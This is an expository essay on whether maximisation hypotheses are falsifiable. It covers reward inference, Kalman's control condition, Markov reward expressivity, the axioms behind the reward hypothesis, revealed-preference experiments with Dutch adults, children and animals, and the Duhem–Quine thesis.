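These constructions assume that the agent maximises perfectly. Real agents make mistakes, so anyone who wants to infer an agent's goal must also judge how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour can't settle both questions. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy. A planner may be rational, short-sighted or forgetful. A planner p and a reward R fit a policy π if

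p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy π completely, so further observation would reveal nothing new. Any reward is still compatible with any policy, because we can define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives.

Three different accounts can explain why an animal always goes to the food. Perhaps food is rewarding and the animal picks the action with the highest reward. Perhaps food is unpleasant and the animal always picks the worst action available. Or perhaps nothing is rewarding and the animal goes to the food out of habit.

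Some other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so it doesn't matter that we can't tell a reward from its double. If we know that an agent is perfectly rational, we can also narrow down its reward by watching it in many environments. This may not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because there the planner is unknown too.

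The perverse accounts can't be rejected for being too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a planner and reward that fit a policy can't together be much simpler than the policy itself. The "always picks the worst" and "habit" accounts require little more than a description of the policy and a few short instructions, which makes them about as simple as any account can be. A realistic account of a person, with the usual biases and lapses of memory, is longer.

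If we reverse both the reward in any realistic account and the way the planner responds to it, we get another account that fits the same behaviour and is only a few characters longer. Preferring the simpler account therefore hardly helps us tell a man who wants to be healthy and makes some mistakes from one who wants to be ill and almost always fails.

The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann claim their result only for "reasonable" languages and call it semi-formal. Designing such a language doesn't seem to help much, because the designer would already need to know the right account.

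This result also threatens the named-quantity claim. "Every animal maximises food" can be false, but "Every animal pursues food, though not always well" fits all behaviour unless someone states beforehand which mistakes to expect. The same is true if we replace food with empowerment or pain. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions we can't derive from observed behaviour. People seem to share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when somebody is irrational.

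### Kalman's condition

The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question about automatic controllers in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He restricted the form of the objective and found that some controllers do not maximise any objective of that form.

Imagine a cart of unit mass on a frictionless track, with a motor that pushes it towards a mark. If x is the cart's position relative to the mark and v is its velocity, the motor might push with a force

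u = −k₁x − k₂v

where k₁ sets how hard the motor pulls the cart to the mark and k₂ sets how hard it brakes. This rule is linear, meaning that doubling both x and v doubles the push. Kalman wanted to know which linear rules minimise a quadratic cost, which is the same as maximising its negative.

In general, the state x is a list of numbers that changes at the rate Fx + gu, and the rule is u = −kx. F, g and k are arrays of fixed numbers. The cost is the total, over all future time, of

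xᵀQx + u²

The first term penalises deviations from the target, with weights given by Q, and can't be negative. The second penalises effort. The observer may choose Q after seeing the rule. Even so, a rule that brings the system to rest can be optimal for a cost of this kind only if

|1 + k(iωI − F)⁻¹g| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω

Here i is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. Apart from some technical requirements, the condition is also sufficient.

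Suppose someone shakes the cart with an oscillating force. The motor reacts, so the total force on the cart is the shaking force plus the motor's force. The condition requires that the total force never swing more widely than the shaking force alone, at any frequency.

For the cart, this means k₂² ≥ 2k₁. If k₁ is 1, k₂ must be at least √2, or about 1.41. A motor with k₁ and k₂ both equal to 1 still brings the cart to rest at the mark, but at one frequency it makes the total force about 15 per cent larger than the shaking, so no choice of weights makes its rule optimal.

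We could detect this by releasing the cart from rest and measuring how far it overshoots. A rule that meets Kalman's condition overshoots by at most 4.3 per cent of the starting distance, while the rule with both numbers at 1 overshoots by about 16 per cent. If we are right about the track and the rule is linear, an overshoot of 16 per cent refutes the claim that the motor minimises some cost of this kind. This is a some-quantity claim, since every cart may have its own weights, but it can still be refuted.

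The claim loses its content if we allow one more kind of term in the cost, the product of the push with the position or velocity. We can then use the cost

(u + k₁x + k₂v)²

which is zero whenever the motor follows its rule and positive whenever it doesn't. Every linear rule that brings the cart to rest is now optimal for some cost. As with Shah's function, we have simply written the policy into the objective.

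### Rewards without memory

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually restrict the objective in another way, by using a Markov reward, which depends on the present state and action but not on how the agent got there. Suppose the only state we record for the alternating animal is "at the fork". If turning one way gives more reward than turning the other, the animal does best by turning that way every time. If both turns give the same reward, all policies do equally well. So no Markov reward makes alternation better than every other policy.

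But if we include the animal's last turn in the state, a reward of 1 for switching sides makes alternation the best policy. Whether the animal counts as an exception therefore depends on what we include in the state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy that depends only on the present state has some Markov reward that fits it. For such a policy, Shah's function is itself a Markov reward.

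Markov rewards have a less obvious limit when more than one policy is acceptable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions, in which an agent should take each action in exactly one state. For instance, the states could be rooms A and B, each with levers 1 and 2, and the agent could start in A and change rooms after every press. It may press 1 in A and 2 in B, or 2 in A and 1 in B, but it shouldn't press the same lever in both.

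Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two levers in A, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards in B. Over one visit to each room, the four policies earn:

| Lever in A | Lever in B | Earnings | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | a₁ + γb₂ | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | a₂ + γb₁ | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | a₁ + γb₁ | No |
| 2 | 2 | a₂ + γb₂ | No |

Later visits multiply all four amounts by the same factor, so they don't affect the comparison. The two acceptable policies together earn a₁ + a₂ + γ(b₁ + b₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than either unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues found that changing the discount factor or the connections between the states doesn't make this possible.

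To find out how common such cases are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no Markov reward. The proportion without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also provided an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there isn't one, so a cleverer observer couldn't have found a reward where the algorithm found none.

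Suppose we watch a hundred animals in the two rooms. Half use one acceptable policy, half use the other, and none presses the same lever in both rooms. We can find a Markov reward that fits each animal separately. But if they all maximise the same Markov reward, pressing the same lever in both rooms must be just as good as what they do. It could still be a coincidence or a habit that none of them does this. If they gave up food to avoid it, however, we would have good evidence against a shared Markov reward, at least with the state described this way.

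The difficulty arises partly because the reward is a single number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a Markov reward with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the two rooms, we could count the presses of each lever separately and require enough of both.

In a related result, Skalse and Abate showed that a single Markov reward can rank all policies as an agent with several rewards does only if that single reward is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose an animal wants to maximise the smaller of its food and water totals. Whether it should eat or drink next depends on how much it has already had of each, so no weighted sum can rank its policies correctly. The claim that one quantity is enough therefore rules something out, provided we restrict what the quantity can depend on.

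### What the reward hypothesis needs

Sutton's reward hypothesis reduces all goals to maximising an expected sum of reward, and Bowling and colleagues worked out which conditions make it true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries that produce different histories with known probabilities. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

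- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't go round in a circle.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If the agent likes an apple best, a banana next and chocolate least, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

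An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The alternating animal's behaviour couldn't contradict this theory because, as Shah notes, most of the axioms concern probabilities, and we observed only a single history.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, these axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true. Let the reward at each step be the amount by which that step raises u. Over three steps, the rewards add up to (u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂) = u₃ − u₀. Maximising the total reward is then the same as maximising u. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

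For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If a step t comes before either of two futures A and B, it implies that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The step may shrink the difference between the two futures or remove it, but can't reverse it. The goal of pressing different levers in the two rooms breaks this rule, because which lever is better in B depends on which one the agent pressed in A. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with a discount of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

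The axioms exclude some goals that people might have. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes incomparable values. Someone may have no common scale on which to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. They add that independence excludes goals sensitive to risk. Continuity excludes absolute priorities, such as refusing any chance of death, however small, for an extra meal.

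The reward hypothesis for Markov rewards could therefore be false, since a single goal that violates one of the axioms would be a counterexample. It is harder to refute by watching behaviour. Bowling and colleagues don't accept the many experiments on human irrationality as counterexamples, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This reply is fair, since the hypothesis is about goals. But if we can explain any choice that seems to contradict the hypothesis by saying the agent pursued its goal badly, we face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and no choice will count against the hypothesis unless we also specify how well agents pursue their goals.

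### Which claims are empty?

The claim that all behaviour maximises some quantity is empty if the objective may be any function of an agent's history. Naming the quantity doesn't help if it never varies, or if defenders of the claim may attribute any failure to a mistake they didn't specify beforehand. A claim that leaves the quantity open but restricts its form can be false, as Kalman's cart shows. Theorists should have a reason for the restriction that doesn't depend on the behaviour in question, since adding a term to the cost function or a memory to the state can make the claim empty again.

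A claim also rules out more behaviour if it requires the same objective in different surroundings. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. If we can write a new reward for every maze, for example, we can fit behaviour that no single reward would fit across all the mazes.

This is useful for testing option maximisation, which these results leave open. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards usually can't express instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Empowerment also depends on what the agent could do. In a maze with a known layout, we could calculate the empowerment of every square and use those values as fixed rewards for being there. If someone then moved a wall, the rewards would be out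 of date, but the formula for empowerment would give new values. Once it has learned about the new wall, an animal that maximises its options should change its route, even if the squares it used to visit look the same, whereas an animal that simply likes those squares should keep going back to them.

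## Which choices would contradict the claim that a person maximises something?

Researchers can test option maximisation by moving a wall in the maze, because the formula then gives new values. Economists who hold that everyone maximises utility have no such formula. In their theory, utility is any number that ranks a person's options, and the ranking may differ between people, so they claim only that each person maximises some quantity. Some philosophers and economists have argued that no observation could refute this claim, because of its logical form alone. Others have described choices that would contradict it, and experimenters have looked for such choices among students, schoolchildren and Dutch households.

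### For every metal, some acid

In the late 1950s, the philosopher John Watkins examined statements of the form "for every x there is some y". *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) gives the example that for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it. We can't verify this, because there may always be another metal to try. We can't refute it either, because a metal that survives a thousand acids might dissolve in the next one. Watkins concluded that observation can neither verify nor refute such statements unless something limits the search, such as a requirement that the acid be in the next room.

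The economist Lawrence Boland applied this argument to maximisation in 1981. According to Boland (1992), in *Principles of economics*, the proper form of the hypothesis is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize". If a critic finds a shopper who doesn't maximise pleasure, money or prestige, a defender can reply that the shopper may maximise something else, and the critic can't check every candidate. Boland thought the hypothesis was not true by definition and could well be false, but that nobody could ever prove it false. He called it metaphysical, meaning that economists don't question it while they use it to explain other things.

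To test a theory, an economist has to build a model of it by adding details, such as a particular equation for demand. If the model's prediction fails, those details may be wrong, not the theory. In *Positive Economics as Optimistic Conventionalism* (1982), Boland argued that refuting the theory itself would require showing that every possible model of it is false, and there are infinitely many.

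Bruce Caldwell, another economist, accepted Boland's conclusion in 1983 but gave different reasons. According to *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999), he objected that the hypothesis doesn't specify what people maximise. He compared it to claiming that everyone maximises "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. He also argued that inconsistent choices would not refute the hypothesis, because the person's tastes or information might have changed between choices.

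Dasgupta and colleagues reject the argument from logical form with a silly example. Suppose someone claims that everyone raised outside a clinic breathed, in their first year, some air pollutant that makes all infants exposed to it bald by the age of 25. This claim has the form "for every person there is some pollutant", and the list of pollutants may be endless. But a single thirty-year-old who was raised outside a clinic and has a full head of hair refutes it. Nobody has to test any pollutants, because the claim implies that this person would be bald whichever pollutant they breathed.

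### Three choices in a circle

Mongin had already found that utility theory has a consequence of this kind. He states the theory as the claim that for every consumer there is a continuous function V that represents their preferences. This claim has Watkins's form, and it does not limit where to look for V.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, finds the mountains at least as good as the city, and finds the city at least as good as the sea. If V represents these preferences, then

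V(sea) > V(mountains) ≥ V(city) ≥ V(sea)

so V(sea) would have to be greater than itself. No function can do this, whether it measures pleasure, prestige or glitch. The three choices therefore contradict the claim without anyone searching through the candidates for V. They also answer Caldwell's complaint that we don't know what glitch is. We may know nothing about it except that people maximise it, and still know that it can't be higher by the sea than by the sea.

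The search for a utility function can end after three choices, while the search for an acid never ends. Mongin considers an explanation of this difference by the economist Herbert Simon, who distinguished observable things from theoretical terms. An acid is something we might come across in a laboratory. A utility function is a term in a theory, and saying that one exists is a claim about the choices it is supposed to fit.

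Simon's example was the claim that there is a number k such that y = kx for every observation. Suppose a weight of 1 kilogram stretches a spring by 2 centimetres, and a weight of 2 kilograms stretches it by 5. The first observation requires k to be 2 and the second requires it to be 2.5, so the claim is false. Mongin points out that the claim becomes empty if we reverse the order and say that for every observation there is a number k such that y = kx, because we can then use 2 for the first weight and 2.5 for the second. In both versions k is a theoretical term, so Simon's distinction can't be the whole explanation. The claim rules something out only if the same k must fit several observations.

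Utility works in the same way. Mongin's V may differ between people, but one V has to fit all of a person's choices. If we could write a new V for each choice, we could say that the sea was best on Monday and the city on Tuesday. Mongin prefers to put the point in terms of logic. We can replace the claim that each consumer has some function with a claim about a named function, U, which says that U(consumer, bundle) agrees with that consumer's choices for all consumers and all bundles of goods. This is an ordinary universal statement, like "all swans are white", and it has the same consequences as the original claim.

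In a note to his book, Boland blamed the difficulty on the incompleteness of the statement, and conceded that it might become refutable once someone completed it with conditions on the function. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about what "something" may stand for. If it may stand for any function of a person's whole history, we can always construct one, as in the previous section, so no counterexample can exist. If it stands for a fixed function of the options themselves, a cycle is a counterexample. Boland held that the hypothesis may be false but nobody could show it. This appears to require a third reading, in which "something" is an aim that may or may not exist in the person's head. Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, rejected both Boland's argument and Mongin's claim that the hypothesis is falsifiable.

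Some parts of utility theory cannot be refuted in this way. Mongin's V is continuous, which roughly means tiny changes in a bundle never cause a jump in its utility. No finite number of choices could show that V jumps, because we could always draw a steep but unbroken curve through the points.

### Revealed preference

In the holiday example, someone who doesn't care where they go may choose the sea over the mountains, the mountains over the city and the city over the sea. These choices are compatible with V being equal for all three. Mongin's contradiction requires at least one strict preference, and a choice alone doesn't show whether a preference is strict.

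Prices can solve this problem. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference by describing rational choice in terms of what people buy and what else they could have bought.

Suppose apples cost 2 each and pears cost 1, and a buyer spends 8 on four apples. Later, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the same buyer spends 8 on four pears. On the first occasion, the buyer could have had two apples and four pears for the same money. On the second, the buyer could have had four apples and two pears. If u is a utility function that rises with the amount of either fruit, the first purchase implies

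u(4 apples) ≥ u(2 apples and 4 pears) > u(4 pears)

and the second implies

u(4 pears) ≥ u(4 apples and 2 pears) > u(4 apples)

If a buyer pays 8 for some apples when some pears would have cost 4, and then pays 8 for the same pears when the same apples would have cost 4, no stable utility function that increases with both fruits fits the two purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this to any number of purchases. If someone buys a bundle x at prices p when they could have afforded y, so that the cost of x, p·x, is at least p·y, they directly reveal that they prefer x to y. If they reveal a preference for x over y, and for y over z, they indirectly reveal a preference for x over z, and so on through a chain of any length. If someone has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, the axiom requires that y cost no more than x at the prices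 at which they bought y. Otherwise they could have bought x instead and had money left over.

Anyone who maximises a stable utility function and always wants more satisfies the axiom. In 1967, the economist Sidney Afriat proved the converse for choices among bundles on a straight budget line. If a finite list of such purchases satisfies the axiom, a continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all of them. Concavity implies that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. We can't use such purchases to reject continuity or concavity separately, because a list that fits some increasing utility function also fits one that is continuous and concave.

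Afriat's theorem weakens Boland's argument about models. An economist could never finish testing utility functions one at a time, but purchases that violate the axiom rule out every increasing utility function at once.

The theorem doesn't cover utility functions that stay the same as the bundle grows. A person with the same utility for every bundle could make any purchases and still be maximising utility, like the agents in the previous section who maximised a reward of zero. The assumption that people want more excludes this case, and it is reasonable for money or for fruit that people can give away, but less reasonable for a tenth plate of pasta.

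Afriat also devised an index of how badly a set of choices violates the axiom. We pretend that the buyer had only a fraction e of each budget, and count x as directly preferred to y only if

e × (p·x) ≥ p·y

The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear, or 1 if there are none to begin with. For the fruit buyer, each purchase cost 8 and the alternative cost 4. If e is greater than 0.5, the buyer still reveals a preference for each bundle over the other, so the contradiction remains. It disappears at 0.5, so the index is 0.5. The buyer wasted up to half of the money, because half would have paid for the bundle that the other purchase showed the buyer preferred. A trader could exploit this by buying each bundle for 4 when it was cheap and selling it to the buyer for 8.

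### Passing by luck

The fruit buyer failed this test, but many buyers would pass it without maximising anything. On the first occasion, the buyer could have spent the whole budget on four apples, eight pears or a mixture of the two. Only the purchases with more than 8/3 apples, a third of this budget line, would have been affordable with money to spare on the second occasion. Likewise, the purchases on the second line with more than 8/3 pears, again a third of the line, would have been affordable with money to spare on the first. The buyer violates the axiom only if both choices fall in these parts. Someone who picked a point at random on each line would do so with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and would therefore pass the test eight times in nine.

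In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of such a test by the proportion of random choosers who fail it. The power of the fruit test is about 0.11. It would be zero if prices stayed the same and the buyer had 16 to spend the second time, because the two budget lines would never cross. Whatever the buyer chose the second time, the first choice could not show that they preferred the first bundle to the second.

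*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) notes two problems with testing the claim on records of household spending. Market prices usually change too little to give the test much power, and the records tend to lump goods into broad categories. A household can pass the test for years just because prices have hardly moved.

In an early experiment at a psychiatric hospital, Raymond Battalio and colleagues changed the prices in the patients' shop by large amounts and recorded what the patients bought. Between 5 and 50 per cent of the patients violated revealed preference, depending on how the researchers allowed for errors in the records. Some patients' tastes might also have changed between purchases. Later experimenters dealt with this by having people make all their choices in one sitting and then carrying out one of them at random. Any choice could be the one carried out, so people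 have a reason to take all of them seriously.

### A test on the Dutch public

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an experiment of this kind over the internet with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a straight line on a graph and clicked somewhere on it to divide an endowment between a blue account and a red account. The slope of the line varied between rounds, so gaining a point in one account could mean giving up several in the other. The computer then selected one of the two accounts, with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one of the 25 rounds at four points to the euro.

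Only 269 people, or 22.8 per cent, had no violations. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so removing a participant's violations would have required cutting the budgets by about 12 per cent on average. Read strictly, these results contradict the claim that each participant maximised a stable, increasing function of the points in the two accounts, because more than three quarters of them made choices that no such function allows.

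But many of the violations were small. The economist Hal Varian had suggested counting anyone with an index above 0.95 as close enough to maximising, and 45.2 per cent of the participants met this standard. Choi and colleagues acknowledge there is no natural threshold, so they compared the participants with 25,000 simulated people who clicked at random. All the simulated people violated the axiom, which gives the test a power of 1, and their average index was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones.

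The participants were far more consistent than random choosers, but they were not perfect maximisers. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much error the hypothesis allows. If it allows none, the results refute it, and even if it accepts an index of 0.95, over half of the participants fall short. More rounds also create more chances for a violation. Because the index depends on the worst violation, a single large mistake can lower a participant's index even if the other 24 choices fit perfectly.

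In a similar laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average index was 0.954, even though they faced 50 lines instead of 25. In the Dutch sample, people with higher incomes, people with more education and younger people scored higher on average. Among those mainly responsible for a household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and several other differences.

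### Crisps, juice and lever presses

Harbaugh and colleagues tested whether children choose as consistently as adults. Their participants were 31 second-graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth-graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each person got 11 lists of three to seven bundles, each containing small bags of potato crisps and boxes of fruit juice. The children circled their favourite bundle on each list, reconsidered their choices, and then received the bundle they had circled on one of the lists.

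| Group | Average number of violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| Second-graders | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth-graders | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random, all bundles equally likely | 8.9 | 0.65 |
| Random, bundles as popular as in the experiment | 8.3 | 0.75 |

Twenty-six per cent of the second-graders and about 60 per cent of the sixth-graders had no violations. Among random choosers who picked each bundle as often as the participants did, 2 per cent had none. This second kind of random chooser is a better null model than the first because it allows for some bundles being more popular. Even the 7-year-olds did much better than either kind of random chooser.

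Among the 37 sixth-graders with available mathematics scores, a score two standard deviations higher went with about 25 per cent fewer violations. The difference was large but not statistically significant in such a small group, so it may have been due to chance. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of second-graders can choose rationally, since children who pass this test might fail a harder one.

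Results from other studies vary with the task. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets for eight goods, and 24 of them violated the axiom. James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and another person under eight budgets, and only 9 per cent violated it at least once. The tests differ in the number of goods, the number of budget lines and how often those lines cross, so the results don't measure a fixed human tendency to maximise.

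Experimenters have given rats and pigeons a simpler version of this test. They increase the number of lever presses required for each portion of one food, and change the total number of presses allowed so that the animal can still get its old diet. An animal that then eats more of that food violates the axiom, because it could have had the new diet before and chose the old one instead. Harbaugh and colleagues cite experiments in which 87 per cent of rats and 81 per cent of pigeons ate less of the food that required more presses, but they consider this test much less rigorous than those for humans.

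The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an index for comparing tests of different difficulty: the proportion of people who pass minus the proportion of all possible behaviour that would pass. Suppose 90 per cent of people passed the fruit test. Since 8/9 of the possible pairs of choices pass, the index would be 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01. In the Dutch experiment only 22.8 per cent passed, but practically no random behaviour did, so the index would be about 0.23, making the result better evidence for maximisation despite the lower pass rate.

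Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied Selten's index to a panel of Spanish consumers. They say it is hard to tell whether a pass is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes", and report that correcting for this with the index can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs.

### Cycles among gambles

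Psychologists have looked for Mongin's kind of cycle more directly. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles, ranging in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The shaded part of a disc showed the chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles and the better chance when they compared the first with the last, which would produce a cycle.

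He selected eight of 18 students because they had seemed inclined to choose this way in a preliminary session, and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. Several usually preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but the last to the first.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclical preference. Suppose a person's ranking varies between three transitive orders, ABC, BCA and CAB, each held on a third of the trials. The person then picks A over B on two thirds of the trials, and likewise B over C and C over A.

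The claim can be refuted even if a person's ranking is allowed to vary. A strict ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If we add up how often the person makes each of these choices, the total therefore can't exceed 200 per cent, however the rankings vary. Someone who made each choice 80 per cent of the time would total 240, which no mixture of rankings could produce in the long run. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings.

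The students whom Tversky studied may still have had cyclical preferences, but his results don't prove it. His results are also weak evidence of how common cycles are, because he selected students who seemed likely to produce them.

### Consistent about what?

Someone who passes all these tests has a stable ranking of the options, or behaves as if they had one. The tests don't show what the ranking is based on. Choi and colleagues point out that a participant who put every point in the blue account in every round would have a perfect score of 1. Those choices would maximise the number of blue points.

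Maximising blue points would be odd, since the computer was equally likely to pay out either account and blue points were often more expensive. A participant who always chose blue would give up points for nothing. To detect this, Choi and colleagues took each participant's 25 choices, added 25 more with the colours swapped, and tested all 50 together. A person who cares only about the possible payoffs should pass, because a point is worth the same in either account. The participant who always chose blue fails badly. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding a small assumption about what people value thus ruled out much of the behaviour that the general claim had allowed.

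Before recruiting undergraduates, Harbaugh and colleagues tried the crisps and juice experiment on graduate students and lecturers in economics, who knew the theory. Most of them chose the bundle at one end of the list every time, because they knew that this would keep them from violating the axiom. Their choices were consistent, but reflected their wish to look rational more than their taste for juice.

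A fixed habit can satisfy the axiom for the same reason. An animal that always takes the largest number of red berries, whatever else is available, has a stable ranking, but it may be following a simple rule without comparing anything. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, a student who kept all the money and a student who always shared it equally could both satisfy the axiom. Their consistency supports the claim that each maximises some quantity, but not the claim that they maximise the same one. A defender of option maximisation would need to show that people's rankings follow the number or variety of futures that the options leave open.

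### Has the observer got the options right?

Dasgupta and colleagues agree with Boland and Caldwell that observation can't falsify the maximisation hypothesis, but they reject the reasons Boland and Caldwell gave. Their own reason is that an observer never knows for certain what options a person has.

One example is a man who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and salad over stew on hot days. An observer who knows nothing about the weather will think his choices are inconsistent. But if we count "stew on a cold day" and "stew on a hot day" as different options, a single ranking fits everything he does.

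Their second example, based on Amartya Sen's work, is a party guest who takes an apple when the tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but an orange when it holds several oranges and only one apple. The guest considers it rude to take the last apple, so taking it is a different option from taking one of many, and the choices only look like a reversal.

People can also appear inconsistent because the result of an action depends on what somebody else does. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Ann picks a row, Ben picks a column, and the two numbers in the chosen cell are what Ann and Ben receive, respectively.

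| Ann's choice | Ben: left | Ben: centre | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

For Ann, middle is never worse than bottom and is sometimes better, so Ben can assume that she won't choose bottom. Right is then his best column, and Ann chooses top and gets 2. Without the middle row, Ben can gain only if Ann chooses bottom, so he chooses centre, and Ann's best reply is bottom. She chooses top over bottom when middle is available and bottom over top when it isn't, although she wants as much money as possible both times. These inconsistent choices among rows don't contradict the claim that she maximises money, because the axiom applies to outcomes, and the outcome of each row depends on what Ben does.

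These examples show that we have to describe the options before we can test for consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues further argue that any option has infinitely many features that might matter to the person, such as the weather, the company or the time of day. If a person's choices violate the axiom, one of these features may have changed, and the observer can't rule out every such change. Passing the test is equally inconclusive, because the person might have failed it under the correct description. They accept that an observer could establish a violation by controlling every conceivable feature of the surroundings and knowing that nothing had been missed, but they doubt that anyone could carry out such an experiment or even describe it coherently.

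This argument is sound if falsifying a hypothesis means proving beyond all doubt that it is false. By that standard, hardly any hypothesis is falsifiable, because somebody who sees a black swan can't rule out that it is a white swan covered in soot. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that their difficulty is an instance of the Duhem–Quine thesis that an experiment always tests several assumptions together. Popper's definition requires only a possible observation that contradicts the theory. The fruit buyer's two purchases are such an observation once someone has stated which bundles count as the same.

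Whether choices can violate the axiom still depends on how we divide up the options. If "four apples in round 1" and "four apples in round 2" are different options, nobody ever faces the same option twice, so no set of choices can violate it. A defender who may add any feature to the description after the choice is made is again using objectives that depend on the whole history. Requiring the description beforehand prevents this.

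The experiments also make some of the possible excuses less likely. Choi and colleagues drew the lines at random, so a change in the participant's surroundings would coincide with a particular pair of lines only by chance. People who committed more violations also tended to have less wealth, which would be puzzling if the experimenters had only misdescribed sensible choices. This gives us some reason to think that the violations were real mistakes. It doesn't prove that those people failed to maximise anything, because if the experimenters' description was wrong for them, the reason it was wrong might also have affected how much they saved.

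A new description of a choice usually has consequences we can test. If the man chooses stew because of the cold, he should also choose it in a chilled dining room in July. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, we can leave him alone with the tray and see whether he takes it.

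## How is the hypothesis rescued after a failed prediction, and when is that legitimate?

A man who eats stew on cold days and salad on hot ones seems to contradict utility theory until we let his preferences depend on the weather. Defenders of the hypothesis that all behaviour maximises one quantity can nearly always find an addition of this kind. The Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, explains why.

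A theory yields a prediction only in combination with auxiliary assumptions. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the reasoning is

if T and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O

If O doesn't happen, at least one of the statements before the comma is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. At the fork, T might be "the animal takes the branch with the higher empowerment" and O "the animal goes right". To derive O from T, we assumed that the animal looks one move ahead, knows about the exits, can fit through them, loses nothing by going to them, makes no mistakes and acts on its own behalf. If it goes left into the dead end, we can blame T or any of these six assumptions. Suppose we were 95 per cent sure of each assumption, independently of the others. The probability that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, so even before the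 animal moved there was about a one in four chance that at least one was false.

### What a defender can change

Each change in the table makes option maximisation consistent with a left turn, and also affects what the hypothesis predicts the animal will do on other occasions.

| Change | Defender's explanation of the left turn | What should happen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The animal follows the maximum occupancy principle, so it sometimes goes left | Under the settings used earlier, it should go right on about 78 per cent of trials |
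| Horizon | It looks days ahead, and starvation would close all its options | It should go right after a large meal |
| Beliefs | It thought the exits were locked | It should go right once it has walked through them |
| Available actions | It is too fat for the exits | It should fail to get through gaps of the same width in other places |
| Costs | The hall is cold, and the cold outweighs 2 bits of empowerment | It should go right if someone heats the hall |
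| Noise | It made a mistake | Left turns should be rare |
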